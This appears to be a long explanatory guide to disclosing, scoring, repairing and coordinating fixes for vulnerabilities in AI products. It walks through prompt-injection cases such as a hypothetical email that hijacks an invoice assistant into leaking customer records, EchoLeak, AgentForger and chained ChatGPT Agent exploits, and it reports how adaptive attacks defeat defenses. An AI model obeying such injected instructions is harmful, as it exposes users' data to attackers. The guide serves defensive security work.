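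The security property test has a practical advantage for deciding whether to accept a vulnerability report, because triage staff can apply it before they know the cause. Labelling a report as AI-related still helps staff send it to someone who can run repeated trials, and count cases later. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) uses the category this way, sorting existing CVE records into attacks on AI, faults in the AI supply chain and unrelated problems. But the property test doesn't help someone who reports a biased hiring model, and Cattell and colleagues want to fill that gap.

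### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure and "working as intended"

The Coordinated Flaw Disclosure proposal defines a flaw as unexpected model behavior outside the "defined intent and scope" of the design. This is narrower than FLARE-AI's definition because the standard is what the vendor has promised in its own documentation.

That documentation is an extended model card. A model card is a public description of a model's purpose and limits, and the extended version covers the whole system, including any filters around the model. Its statement of intent contains a mission and, where possible, measurable targets. In one of the paper's examples, the vendor of a malware detector promises a false-positive rate of 0.001 and a false-negative rate of 0.1 for every customer with more than 100 devices. A customer with enough data can show that the detector has missed a target. The scope statement lists known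 problems that the vendor can't or won't fix within the next year.

A report then goes through up to three stages:

1. The vendor checks that the examples support the claim.
2. The vendor decides whether the behavior is in scope and violates the stated intent. It can ask for more data or reject the report on statistical grounds.
3. If the vendor rejects the report for any reason, the finder can appeal to an independent panel. The panel can examine confidential data from the vendor that the finder isn't allowed to see.

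The vendor keeps the examples from each accepted report and reruns them automatically on later versions, since a problem can return after retraining. Under the card's "common use" clause, a use the card doesn't mention also comes into scope if enough people start using a general-purpose model for it.

In January 2026, researchers at XM Cyber reported that an attacker with minimal permissions in Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI applications, could take over highly privileged accounts that Google manages for the customer. According to The Hacker News, this could let the attacker read chat sessions and a model's stored memories, or gain full control of a cluster of machines. Google replied that the services were "working as intended". That left customers to review everyone with the Viewer role, which administrators normally grant for read-only access.

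Under Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, Google's reply would be a rejection at the second stage, and the researchers could appeal. This improves on ordinary disclosure, in which a finder's only recourse after a rejection is to publish, as Cattell and colleagues note. The panel could also recommend a temporary safeguard or public disclosure even if it agreed that the problem was out of scope.

The standard the panel would apply is less satisfactory. Google would have written the card, and it could list the behavior as a known limitation that it didn't plan to change. The behavior might not even count as a flaw, because the problem lies in cloud permissions rather than in anything a model did. The older definition handles it better. If a read-only role can lead to full control, it breaks a rule that most administrators would assume, whether or not Google wrote it down. Google could answer that the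 permissions work as documented and that customers granted too many of them, which would make this a configuration error. An outside panel would be well placed to settle that question, but it should consider what a customer could reasonably expect from a Viewer role as well as what Google intended.

The proposal works better when the vendor has explained its rules in advance. For example, a panel could uphold Anthropic's exclusion for the mode in which Claude Code edits files without asking, because a user could have read the exclusion before turning the mode on.

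Cattell and colleagues planned to try out the whole process at the DEF CON event where hackers tested OLMo, but the published lessons mostly concern evidence. The Allen Institute had volunteered to take part, so the event is weak evidence that a company in Google's position would accept an outside ruling. Model cards still have no standard format, and without one the panel would often have little to judge a report against.

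### When an AI vulnerability gets a CVE identifier

Vendors and coordinators called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) issue CVE identifiers. According to Spring and colleagues' summary of CNA conventions, an identifier belongs to a vulnerability in a product or protocol and applies to every copy of that product. CNAs don't assign identifiers to categories of weakness, single installations or configuration errors.

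Frameworks and harnesses fit these conventions well. LangChain, Flowise and Claude Code all have CVE identifiers for vulnerabilities in particular versions, so a deployer can check whether its own version is affected. Prompt injection in general can't have a CVE identifier because it is a category of vulnerability. A mistake one company makes in connecting an agent to its own database wouldn't normally qualify for one either.

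Models are harder to classify. Spring and colleagues asked what would change if the CVE program gave identifiers to learning algorithms or to trained models. An identifier for an algorithm would cover a vast number of unrelated products. A trained model that people download is more like ordinary software, since every copy is the same. A reasonable objection to NVIDIA's position is that if someone hid a backdoor in a popular model file, a CVE identifier would help deployers find the affected copies.

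Vulnerabilities in hosted services can also get identifiers, as EchoLeak did. GCVE (2025) reproduces EchoLeak's record, which is tagged "exclusively-hosted-service" and has a dash in place of a version number, since customers never had a version to install. Researchers and customers can use the identifier to refer to the vulnerability, but not to work out what to upgrade.

Vendors decide many of these cases under their own policies. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE identifiers to technical vulnerabilities in its products and services that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. It does this for vulnerabilities that outsiders report, but not for those it finds through its standard internal security processes. Comparing vendors by their CVE counts therefore misses some fixed vulnerabilities in hosted products.

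OpenAI and Anthropic recently gained temporary permission to assign CVE identifiers to vulnerabilities that their models find in certain other software, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI 'vulnpocalypse'*. The CVE Program tells researchers in its pilot for AI laboratories to consider how people actually use the software. They should not assign an identifier if outside input could reach the fault only in an installation that is unsupported or has no meaningful relevance to security.

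If no other CNA covers a product, a finder can ask a CNA of last resort for a CVE identifier. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* allow these organizations to save effort by not notifying some suppliers and not publishing advisories, so a finder who obtains an identifier this way should still contact the vendor directly.

In the invoice leak, the small firm should obtain an identifier if customers install the assistant, so that they can check their version. If the firm hosts it, an identifier is optional but still useful, especially if customers need to investigate whether anyone stole their records.

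### Working out EchoLeak's score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. EchoLeak has two published scores, both calculated with the same version 3.1 equations. Microsoft gave it 9.3 (critical), and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the National Vulnerability Database, gave it 7.5 (high).

The person scoring a vulnerability answers eight questions. Four concern how easy it is to attack: the attack vector (AV), attack complexity (AC), privileges required (PR) and user interaction (UI). Three concern the damage to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). The last is scope, which asks whether the damage extends beyond the vulnerable component to something under separate security control. CVSS gives each answer except scope a fixed weight, and scope determines which equations apply. NIST's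 *CVSS v3.1 Equations* sets them out as follows, with ISC as the combined measure of damage:

```
exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
ISC            = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

If scope is unchanged:
  impact = 6.42 × ISC
  score  = round up( impact + exploitability )

If scope is changed:
  impact = 7.52 × (ISC − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISC − 0.02)^15
  score  = round up( 1.08 × (impact + exploitability) )
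```

The score can't exceed 10, and rounding always goes up to the next tenth. The answers in GCVE's copy of the record give these results:

| Component | Microsoft | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network (0.85) | Network (0.85) |
| Attack complexity | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) |
| Privileges required | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| User interaction | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| Scope | **Changed** | **Unchanged** |
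| Confidentiality | High (0.56) | High (0.56) |
| Integrity | **Low (0.22)** | **None (0)** |
| Availability | None (0) | None (0) |
| Exploitability | 3.887 | 3.887 |
| ISC | 0.6568 | 0.56 |
| Impact | 4.717 | 3.595 |
| Total before rounding | 9.293 | 7.482 |
| Score | 9.3 | 7.5 |

NIST and Microsoft reached different scores only because they rated scope and integrity differently. Changing only the scope in NIST's assessment gives 8.6, changing only the integrity rating gives 8.2, and changing both gives Microsoft's 9.3.

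Neither organization explains its answers in the record, but one can make a case for each. Copilot collected material from an employee's mailbox and internal documents, and the data left through the employee's browser and a Teams service. The scope changed if these count as separate systems, but not if Microsoft 365 counts as one system under one owner. The attacker also controlled part of what Copilot wrote, which could justify a low rating for integrity. NIST's answer fits Microsoft's title for the vulnerability, which describes it only as information disclosure.

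Microsoft and NIST agree that the attack needs no user interaction, but this is debatable. The employee didn't have to click anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question after the email arrived. If that counts as interaction, the weight of 0.85 falls to 0.62, Microsoft's score becomes 8.2, and NIST's becomes 6.5. Reasonable people could therefore rate the same attack anywhere from medium to critical. A vendor should publish its answers along with the score, so that a deployer who disagrees with an answer can recalculate the score.

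### What the score leaves out

The *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, published by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), states that the base score describes a vulnerability's constant characteristics and assumes the reasonable worst case across different installations. The score has no metric for how often an attack succeeds, such as the finder's 14 leaks in 50 trials. The closest metric, attack complexity, can only be low or high, so it can't distinguish an attack that works 28% of the time from one that works every time. The base score also doesn't record whether an agent asks for approval before it acts, how many other systems it can reach, or whether it retains an attacker's instructions in the next session.

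CVSS has optional adjustments for some other circumstances. Microsoft's entry lists the attack code as unproven and an official fix as available, which lowers the score from 9.3 to 8.1. Separate systems estimate the likelihood of attacks. One of them, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. Such estimates can mislead when a service is hosted. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows the system's estimate for EchoLeak rising from about 0.1% in July 2025 to 11.3% later, although Microsoft had repaired its servers before publishing the vulnerability.

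OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing a scoring system for AI agents called AIVSS. Version 0.8 begins with a CVSS score and adds to it according to what the agent can do. An assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors:

- how far it acts without human approval
- the reach of its tools
- whether ordinary language controls its actions
- how much it relies on information from its surroundings
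- how much its behavior varies for identical inputs
- how hard its decisions are to trace
- whether it keeps memories between sessions
- whether it can change identity or role
- whether it works with other agents
- whether it can modify itself

The assessor adds up the factors and applies these formulas:

```
uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier
AIVSS  = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor
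```

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the vulnerability, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if neither is true. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or no safeguards to 0.67 for strong, tested ones.

Suppose the invoice leak has a CVSS score of 7.0. The assistant might get 1 each for autonomy, tools, language control, variable behavior and memory, and 0.5 each for context and traceability, for a total of 6. The uplift is then 3 × 0.6 × 0.97, or about 1.7, and the final score is 8.7 with no safeguards. If the firm claimed strong safeguards, the score would fall to 5.9, below the original CVSS score. The assessor's opinion of the safeguards can therefore affect the result more than the ten factors.

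AIVSS accounts for autonomy much better than for success rates. OWASP writes that assessors must think about probability when scoring agents, but the formula has no term for a measured success rate, so a vulnerability that works once in a thousand attempts could get the same score as one that works every time. The formula also adds points if the agent's behavior is unpredictable, even though this can make a particular attack less reliable.

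OWASP calls the 0.67 figure provisional until organizations report how well their safeguards work. It also warns against averaging scores or treating a 9.7 as worse than a 9.4, since both are critical. AIVSS requires a CVSS version 4.0 score, so neither of EchoLeak's published scores is a valid starting point. Version 4.0 handles one of the disagreements over EchoLeak more clearly because it replaces the scope question with separate ratings for damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems.

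The most useful part of AIVSS may be its advice on large uplifts, where a minor software fault gets a high score mainly because of the agent around it. OWASP recommends restricting the agent's tools, memory or autonomy before working on the fault itself. A small vendor could follow that advice without calculating anything. For the invoice leak, the firm should record the CVSS answers, the 14 leaks in 50 trials and what the assistant can do without approval, and use all three to decide how urgent the repair is.

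### More reports, and better ones

Triage teams are now making these decisions far more often. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) summarizes research that Google's threat intelligence group published on September 30. Vulnerability disclosures across all software rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. More than 1,500 of the vulnerabilities disclosed this year were related to AI, and 782 of those were in frameworks for running agents.

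Google also compared vulnerabilities probably discovered by AI tools to the rest. Half of the AI discoveries allowed remote code execution, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 58% of the AI discoveries medium risk and 39% low risk, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. That leaves about 3% above medium in both groups, so AI tools found a smaller share of low-risk problems but not a larger share of the most serious ones. Google cautions that researchers often point these tools at critical infrastructure, which would produce more important findings regardless of the tools' abilities. It also thinks that public data undercount AI discoveries.

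Few of the vulnerabilities disclosed each month lead to known attacks. Google counted an average of 18 exploited vulnerabilities a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. Only a handful of the AI-related vulnerabilities were among those exploited. Evidence that attacks have begun is therefore a good reason to handle a report first. A lack of such evidence is less reassuring than it used to be, since attackers exploited one vulnerability found by an AI tool within four days of its disclosure.

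AI tools have both hurt and helped the maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data. They stopped paying for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026, after a flood of worthless AI-generated submissions. They also moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. *curl security moves again* (2026) calls that move a mistake, and the project returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without payments.

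By April the maintainers no longer considered slop a problem. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), they report that submissions were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was already more than double that of earlier years. They confirmed 15–16% of the reports as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the flood. More of the other reports identified ordinary bugs than before. Ending the payments may have discouraged careless reporters, but the change of platform and better AI tools could also explain the improvement, and one project's experience isn't enough to separate these causes.

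Higher-quality reports have not reduced the maintainers' work. They receive four times as many reports as before and confirm a similar share, so they have about four times as many vulnerabilities to fix and four times as many other reports to read. Participants in a July meeting described in the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026) called on organizations that depend on open-source software to contribute more money, expertise, patches and tools.

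Vendors can automate part of the work with a script that reruns a finder's test in an isolated copy of the product, much as Cattell and colleagues propose, and rejects a report that lacks the necessary files. A model's opinion that a vulnerability is real is a poor substitute for that test. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, on an AI-generated report that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. He found the word amusing because the AI itself had confirmed them.

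If an AI vendor uses a model to sort incoming reports, a report about prompt injection might hijack that model, because such reports normally include the text that hijacked the product. The sorting model should have no access to other unpublished reports, and it should need a person's approval to close a case or send a message.

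## Fixing the vulnerability and testing the fix

Once the small firm has accepted the report on the invoice assistant, its options range from switching off the leaking feature the same day to spending months rebuilding the product. The table lists them, starting with the quickest, with rough time estimates for a company of this size.

| Repair | Who can do it | How fast | What it breaks | What it leaves open |
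|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable web requests | The firm, or the deployer if there is a setting | Hours | Checks of suppliers' websites | A stranger's text can still change the summary |
| Narrow the database account's permissions | The deployer | Hours to days | Tasks that needed wider access | Whatever the account can still read |
| Filter incoming emails or outgoing requests | The firm | Days | Some genuine emails and requests | Anything the filter fails to recognize |
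| Change the harness to block lookups while outside mail is in the prompt | The firm (a framework's maintainers, if the fault is there) | Days to weeks | Tasks that combine emails and customer records | Other routes to the same records |
| Retrain the model | The model's developer | Weeks to months | Possibly some harmless requests, which the model may now refuse | New wordings of the attack |
| Redesign the data flow | The firm | Months | Free-form questions about emails | False values in the data that still gets through |

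Slower fixes generally last longer, except for retraining, which is slow but not especially lasting. The firm can combine the other fixes by disabling web requests now and restoring them when the harness change is ready.

OpenAI offers a version of the quickest repair as a ChatGPT setting called Lockdown Mode, which turns off tools that an attacker could use to send data out, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. Web browsing shows only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Users also lose agent mode, deep research, image retrieval and file downloads, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, and OpenAI thinks most people don't need the setting. OpenAI acknowledges that a stored page can still contain an injection, in a passage quoted in Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds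 Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). Administrators choose which connected apps stay on, and an attacker could still send data out through any app with network access.

A redesign would keep the stranger's text away from the tools altogether. A model call without tools could read each email and return only a supplier number, an amount and a due date. Ordinary code would check each value's format, and the assistant that can look up customers would see only those values. A dishonest supplier could still get a wrong amount into the summary, so the clerk would need to compare the amount with the order before paying.

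### Blocking the action instead of the wording

Training the model on the stranger's email may teach it to ignore that passage, but the attacker can rephrase it. Stopping the leak in the harness is easier because, however the email is worded, the leak requires a customer lookup and then a web request to an outside address. The harness can block that combination without interpreting the email.

Training on examples of attacks helps against similar attacks. But *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) finds that this training is brittle when the examples cover too few of the strategies an attacker might use.

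If a jailbreak gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, the explanation is itself the harm. There is no separate action to block, so the developer has to rely largely on training, classifiers and monitoring. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several months of such work with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports on its safeguards against biological misuse. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product's software, corrected how it enforced its policies, or trained its classifiers. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past all the safeguards, and its attempts set off many warnings. An ordinary attacker would have had a harder time, because AISI's testers had inside information and OpenAI had switched off account bans for them.

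### What 50 clean trials show

The firm decides to change the harness. It can test the new rule by replacing the model with a short script that asks for a customer lookup and then a web request, as if an attacker had written the model's output. The harness should block this sequence every time. An engineer should write one such test for each tool that can read records or send data, and run a week of real invoices to check that the clerks can still work.

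Repeated trials with the real model help check the whole product, and they are essential if the repair depends on the model's behavior. The engineer sends the finder's email 50 more times and sees no leaks. If the leak rate were still 17%, the low end of the finder's original interval, the chance of 50 clean trials would be less than one in 10,000, so the repair has clearly lowered the rate.

It doesn't follow that the rate is now zero. If the attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit at one-sided 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

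```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

The limit is one-sided because, after no leaks at all, the only question is how high the rate could still be. For 50 trials it is 5.8%, and for 300 it is 1.0%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answers. Even a low rate can matter over 100 attempts:

| Trials with no leak | Upper limit on the leak rate | Chance of at least one leak in 100 attempts at that rate |
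|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | Over 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10% |

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* summarizes tests by US AISI, a part of NIST now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). When testers repeated their attacks several times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had had an independent 57% chance on each attempt, a single repeat would have raised the rate to 82%. Some attacks probably worked almost every time and others almost never. The firm would therefore learn more from trying a variety of emails than from sending the same one 300 times.

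### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who sees one email fail will change it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections with attacks adapted to each defense. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defenses were near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defenses that had done well on fixed tests. Its adaptive tests used only 40 cases, which the researchers had picked for being vulnerable, so the 50% isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

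*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) shows how long a defense can appear to work before it fails. The researchers put three secrets in a model's instructions and had another model try to extract them with ten attacks per round, building on the most successful attacks so far. After 25 rounds, none of the defenses they tested had reached the level of leakage they call critical. In longer runs, all five defenses that relied on a model reached it, the first after 39 rounds and the last after 277, or about 2,770 attacks. A vendor that stopped testing after 250 attacks could easily have overestimated all five.

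An output filter in ordinary code did much better. It blocked any answer containing text from the secret instructions, and the researchers recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks, half of them against a setup that also included the other defenses. This supports putting the final check outside the model, but the scoring program also looked for exact text, so an answer that disguised a secret could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defenses. Their results also give some support to combining imperfect defenses. With all of them active except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything, and those leaked only minor fragments.

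A failed adaptive attack doesn't prove much, since the attacker may have been weak. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on a retraining defense, therefore claims robustness only against fixed attacks, even though an automated attacker made no progress against the retrained model.

The firm could give the finder or another outside tester the repaired version and a set number of attempts, then record what they tried. The formula for clean trials doesn't apply here, because the attempts aren't repeated samples of one attack. The firm should test again whenever it changes the model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents and succeeded at least once against each of 13 leading models. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were especially likely to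 work on the weaker ones.

### The same fault somewhere else

A software fix can also be too narrow. Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications, had a vulnerability that let anyone run code on a server without logging in, and attackers exploited it in 2025. The maintainers added a login check to the affected web address. HackerNoon's *CVE-2026-33017 Unauthenticated RCE in Langflow's Public Flow Endpoint Explained* describes how the researcher Aviral Srivastava found another address that led to the same code-execution function, which still had no sandbox.

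A login check wouldn't work at that address, because it serves applications that their owners have made public. Srivastava, quoted in The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026), proposes stopping visitors from supplying their own application definitions, so that the server runs only the ones it has stored. This removes the dangerous input, and a sandbox around the function would limit the damage if someone found yet another route to it.

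Dong and colleagues merged 597 records from advisory databases, vendors' accounts and bug reports into a set of 251 AI infrastructure vulnerabilities, and found the same patterns of fault in several projects. One project, llama_index, had more than 17 variants of a SQL injection across its database modules. The researchers also built a tool, InfraScope, to find such variants.

InfraScope starts from a published vulnerability. An AI agent works out how untrusted input reached the dangerous operation and which check was missing. It also maps the modules of another project. An inspection agent then looks for possible vulnerabilities in the modules that do similar work. A verification agent checks each one against the code and, if it is safe, tries the attack in an isolated container.

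The researchers tested the tool with eight known vulnerabilities and 20 target projects. They compared it with Claude Code and with Vulnhalla, which uses a language model to filter the results of a conventional code scanner. They then manually reviewed every candidate that any of the tools reported.

| Tool | Genuine variants | False alarms | Missed variants | Tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
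| InfraScope | 24 | 7 | 45 | 52 |
| Claude Code | 25 | 39 | 44 | 384 |
| Vulnhalla | 10 | 16 | 59 | 15 |

InfraScope's main advantage is that it wastes less of a maintainer's time, since 77% of its reports were genuine, compared with 39% of Claude Code's. It found only about a third of the known variants, and all three tools may have missed others. Several false alarms concerned features that are supposed to run code, such as a notebook controlled by an authorized user. InfraScope missed many variants because it was limited to three search rounds per project. In one project, it reported the missing candidates after eight rounds, at about three times the cost.

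The researchers found over 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities, including those from a separate study of the agent software OpenClaw. Maintainers had acknowledged 11 of them, and four had CVE identifiers. A maintainer who has just fixed a vulnerability should therefore search the project for other routes to the same operation, but shouldn't take an empty result from a tool like the researchers' as proof that there are none.

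### Repairing a service and upgrading a library

Users of a hosted product have nothing to upgrade, so how soon they are protected depends on the vendor. In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and other software on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI, CAISI found two vulnerabilities that, in certain circumstances, could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent during a session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into.

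CAISI first thought that other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combined attack worked about 50% of the time. CAISI reported this immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

CAISI's own account, in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), confirms that CAISI and OpenAI worked together to identify security issues and refers readers to OpenAI's post for the improvements. The number of vulnerabilities and the repair time come from OpenAI's post, not CAISI's account. OpenAI doesn't explain what it changed. Breaking any link would have stopped this particular chain, but if OpenAI had blocked only the hijacking attack, somebody might have combined the two software faults with a different hijacking attack.

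Other repairs to hosted services have taken longer. Townsend reports in SecurityWeek that OpenAI took four days, from June 4 to June 8, 2026, to fix AgentForger, a vulnerability involving a hidden agent that followed instructions an attacker sent by email. The security company Aurascape says that OpenAI confirmed one of Aurascape's reports the day it arrived in August 2025 and patched the vulnerability within two weeks. Companies are less likely to publicize slow repairs, such as Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak, which took from January to May 2025.

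Once maintainers publish a fix for a library or a tool that people run themselves, users have to install it before attackers exploit the vulnerability. Langflow's maintainers published their advisory on the second vulnerability on March 17, 2026, and the security company Sysdig saw the first attempts to exploit it within 20 hours. No attack code was public, so the attackers had worked from the advisory. Organizations typically take about 20 days to install a patch, according to an estimate by Rapid7, another security company, cited in The Hacker News. CISA gave US federal agencies until April 8, 22 days after the advisory, to install the fix.

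The fix was initially available only in a development version of Langflow, which many organizations would hesitate to run on a production server. They could restrict access to the server with a firewall until a stable version appeared. Maintainers can shorten the wait by releasing a security fix separately from new features, so deployers have less to test before installing it.

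## Coordinating several suppliers and publishing the advisory

The firm that makes the invoice assistant can repair its own harness without asking anybody. During the repair, its engineer discovers that the code for sending web requests came from a sample application, which the framework's two volunteers publish to show newcomers how to use their library. The library itself still needs no fix, but the sample allows requests to any address while a stranger's text is in the prompt, and other companies have built assistants from it. If the firm publishes its fix alone, attackers can read it and look for the same fault in those companies' products.

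When a vulnerability affects several suppliers, everyone involved should try to publish at the same time, so that users get one clear set of instructions. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* gives this as the goal of the US agency's program. Publishing together takes some preparation, because the suppliers have different release schedules and may not know about each other.

### Mapping who is affected

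The first job is to list everyone who can change something, and what each of them needs to know.

| Party | Role in the invoice case | What it can change | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework's maintainers | Publish the sample | The sample and its documentation | The full report |
| Maker of the assistant | Copied the sample | Its own harness | It already has the report |
| Other application vendors | Copied the sample too | Their own harnesses | The fault, the proposed fix and a test |
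| Model developer | Supplies the hosted model | How often the model obeys the email | The email and the trial results |
| Deployers | Run the assistants | Account permissions, the web-request setting | A precaution now and the details later |

The maintainers can search public code for a distinctive passage from the sample and check which companies have reported bugs in it, but they will still miss some companies that use it. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* notes that many commercial products contain open-source code but few vendors document it. After attackers compromised the logging tool Log4j in 2021, CISA and private companies needed months to find and fix the affected software.

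The list should separate vendors that have checked their products from vendors that haven't answered. A company that copied the sample but removed the web-request tool can reply that it isn't affected and explain why. Its customers will want that answer on publication day.

Sometimes nobody can draw up such a list, as CERT/CC found with its early notice on classifiers. Carnegie Mellon University says CERT/CC can now draw on the university's AI Security Incident Response Team for AI reports that arrive through FLARE-AI. In the invoice case, each copy of the sample has an owner, even if some owners are hard to find.

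### Deciding who hears first

The framework's maintainers should hear about the vulnerability first, since the other vendors will probably adapt their fix. The maintainers are two volunteers with day jobs who can't negotiate with a dozen companies, so they can then ask CERT/CC to coordinate.

The other application vendors should all hear about the vulnerability on the same day. If one learns of it two weeks before the rest, it may release a fix that exposes its competitors' customers. CERT/CC's guide includes "Avoid surprise" among its principles, on the grounds that surprises tend to make a disclosure go worse.

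The model developer can be told at the same time. If the finder's email also works on other developers' models, those developers need the report too, but confidentiality terms may hinder sharing it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that under older disclosure norms, a finder could share a vulnerability privately with other affected parties during the embargo. They want today's non-disclosure agreements to explicitly allow this, along with reports to governments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an information-sharing agreement that covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask it to publish how much the companies use the agreement.

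Deployers usually learn of a vulnerability last because there are so many of them. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking the report, telling five would carry a 5% risk of a leak, and telling 50 a 39% risk. But their data is at stake, so CISA may work with vendors, where possible and necessary, to give affected users time to obtain and test a fix before publication.

More simply, the small firm can tell its customers that the assistant has a security problem, ask them to switch off web requests, and promise the details by a certain date. An attacker who sees the message will learn roughly where to look. That risk seems worth taking here, because customers lose only the checks of suppliers' websites and switching off web requests completely blocks the known route. The risk would be harder to justify if the precaution only made the attack less likely.

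### Setting the embargo

Published embargo periods vary widely. Project Zero's convention is 90 days. The AI security company HiddenLayer allows 60 days in its *Responsible disclosure policy*, with a possible 30-day extension. CISA negotiates dates with vendors, but if a vendor doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable schedule, CISA may publish 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor, even without a fix. OpenAI sets no default period when it reports vulnerabilities in other people's software.

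The start date of the disclosure period also matters. HiddenLayer counts from the day its researchers discover a vulnerability or receive a written report of it, so a vendor notified a week later has a week less to respond. The problem is worse with several suppliers, because a company that the finder identifies on day 50 of a 60-day embargo has ten days to do what the first vendor had two months to do.

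In the invoice case, the finder told the firm at the start that publication would follow in 90 days. The parties could keep that date as the outer limit and plan to finish earlier:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The finder reports the leak to the small firm |
| 20 | The firm traces the fault to the sample and, with the finder's agreement, tells the maintainers |
| 27 | The maintainers confirm the fault and ask CERT/CC to coordinate |
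| 30 | The other application vendors and the model developer receive the report |
| 60 | Every vendor that ships software to customers has a tested fix |
| 75 | Everyone publishes |
| 90 | The finder may publish even if somebody isn't ready |

The 15 days between the planned date and the finder's limit leave room for a vendor that joins late. The parties should also agree in advance on what would end the embargo early. Evidence of attacks is the clearest reason. A leak or a second finder who plans to publish would also be reason enough, because the parties could no longer control when the vulnerability becomes public.

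### Agreeing on fixes and releasing them

Each vendor tests the repair in its own product, since the sample's fix may not suit a rewritten harness. The maintainers can help by sending vendors the scripted test that attempts a customer lookup and then a web request. If a vendor's harness blocks that sequence, the vendor has closed this attack route, even if its code differs from the sample's.

Vendors that host their assistants should deploy the fix as soon as it works. Outsiders can't read the code on a company's servers, so an early fix reveals little and protects customers for the rest of the embargo. Vendors that ship software have to wait for the agreed date because attackers can compare the new version with the old one to find the flaw. Anyone can watch an open-source project's code, so the framework's maintainers should prepare the fix in a private copy and make it public on the day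 of the advisory.

Nobody should hold up publication for the model developer, since the harness changes stop the leak without any retraining.

On the publication date, each company publishes its own notice. Every notice should cite the CVE identifier for the fault in the sample, so that a deployer who receives three notices can see that they concern one problem. If a company found a separate fault while making its repair, that fault needs its own identifier, or somebody will install one fix and assume it covers both. The three accounts of Gemini CLI's vulnerabilities show how confusing it is when public records describe different parts of a repair.

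### Reaching people who copied the code

Upgrading a library won't fix sample code that companies have copied into their own products. Tools that warn developers about outdated libraries probably won't detect the copied code either, because they look for a package name and a version.

After publication, the maintainers can repeat their code search and write to the owners of the copies they find, using each project's private channel if it has one. They should also correct the sample and put a dated warning at the top of its documentation, because new users will keep copying from old tutorials. The advisory can describe the faulty code so that developers recognize it, including those who made the same mistake independently. For example, it could describe a function that sends a web request to whatever address the model supplies, with no list of permitted sites.

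### Writing the advisory

A deployer reading the advisory wants to know whether it applies to them and what to do today. The maintainers' notice might read like this:

| Part | What the advisory says |
|---|---|
| Affected | The sample application in releases 2.0 to 2.6, and any product built from it. The library is not affected. |
| Cause | The sample sends web requests to any address the model supplies, even when the prompt contains text from outsiders. |
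| Consequence | Someone who can send an email to the assistant's mailbox may obtain customer records. |
| Fix | Release 2.7 limits requests to a list of permitted sites. Products built from the sample need the same change in their own code. |
| Until then | Switch off the web-request tool. |
| What remains | Text in an email can still change what the assistant writes. |
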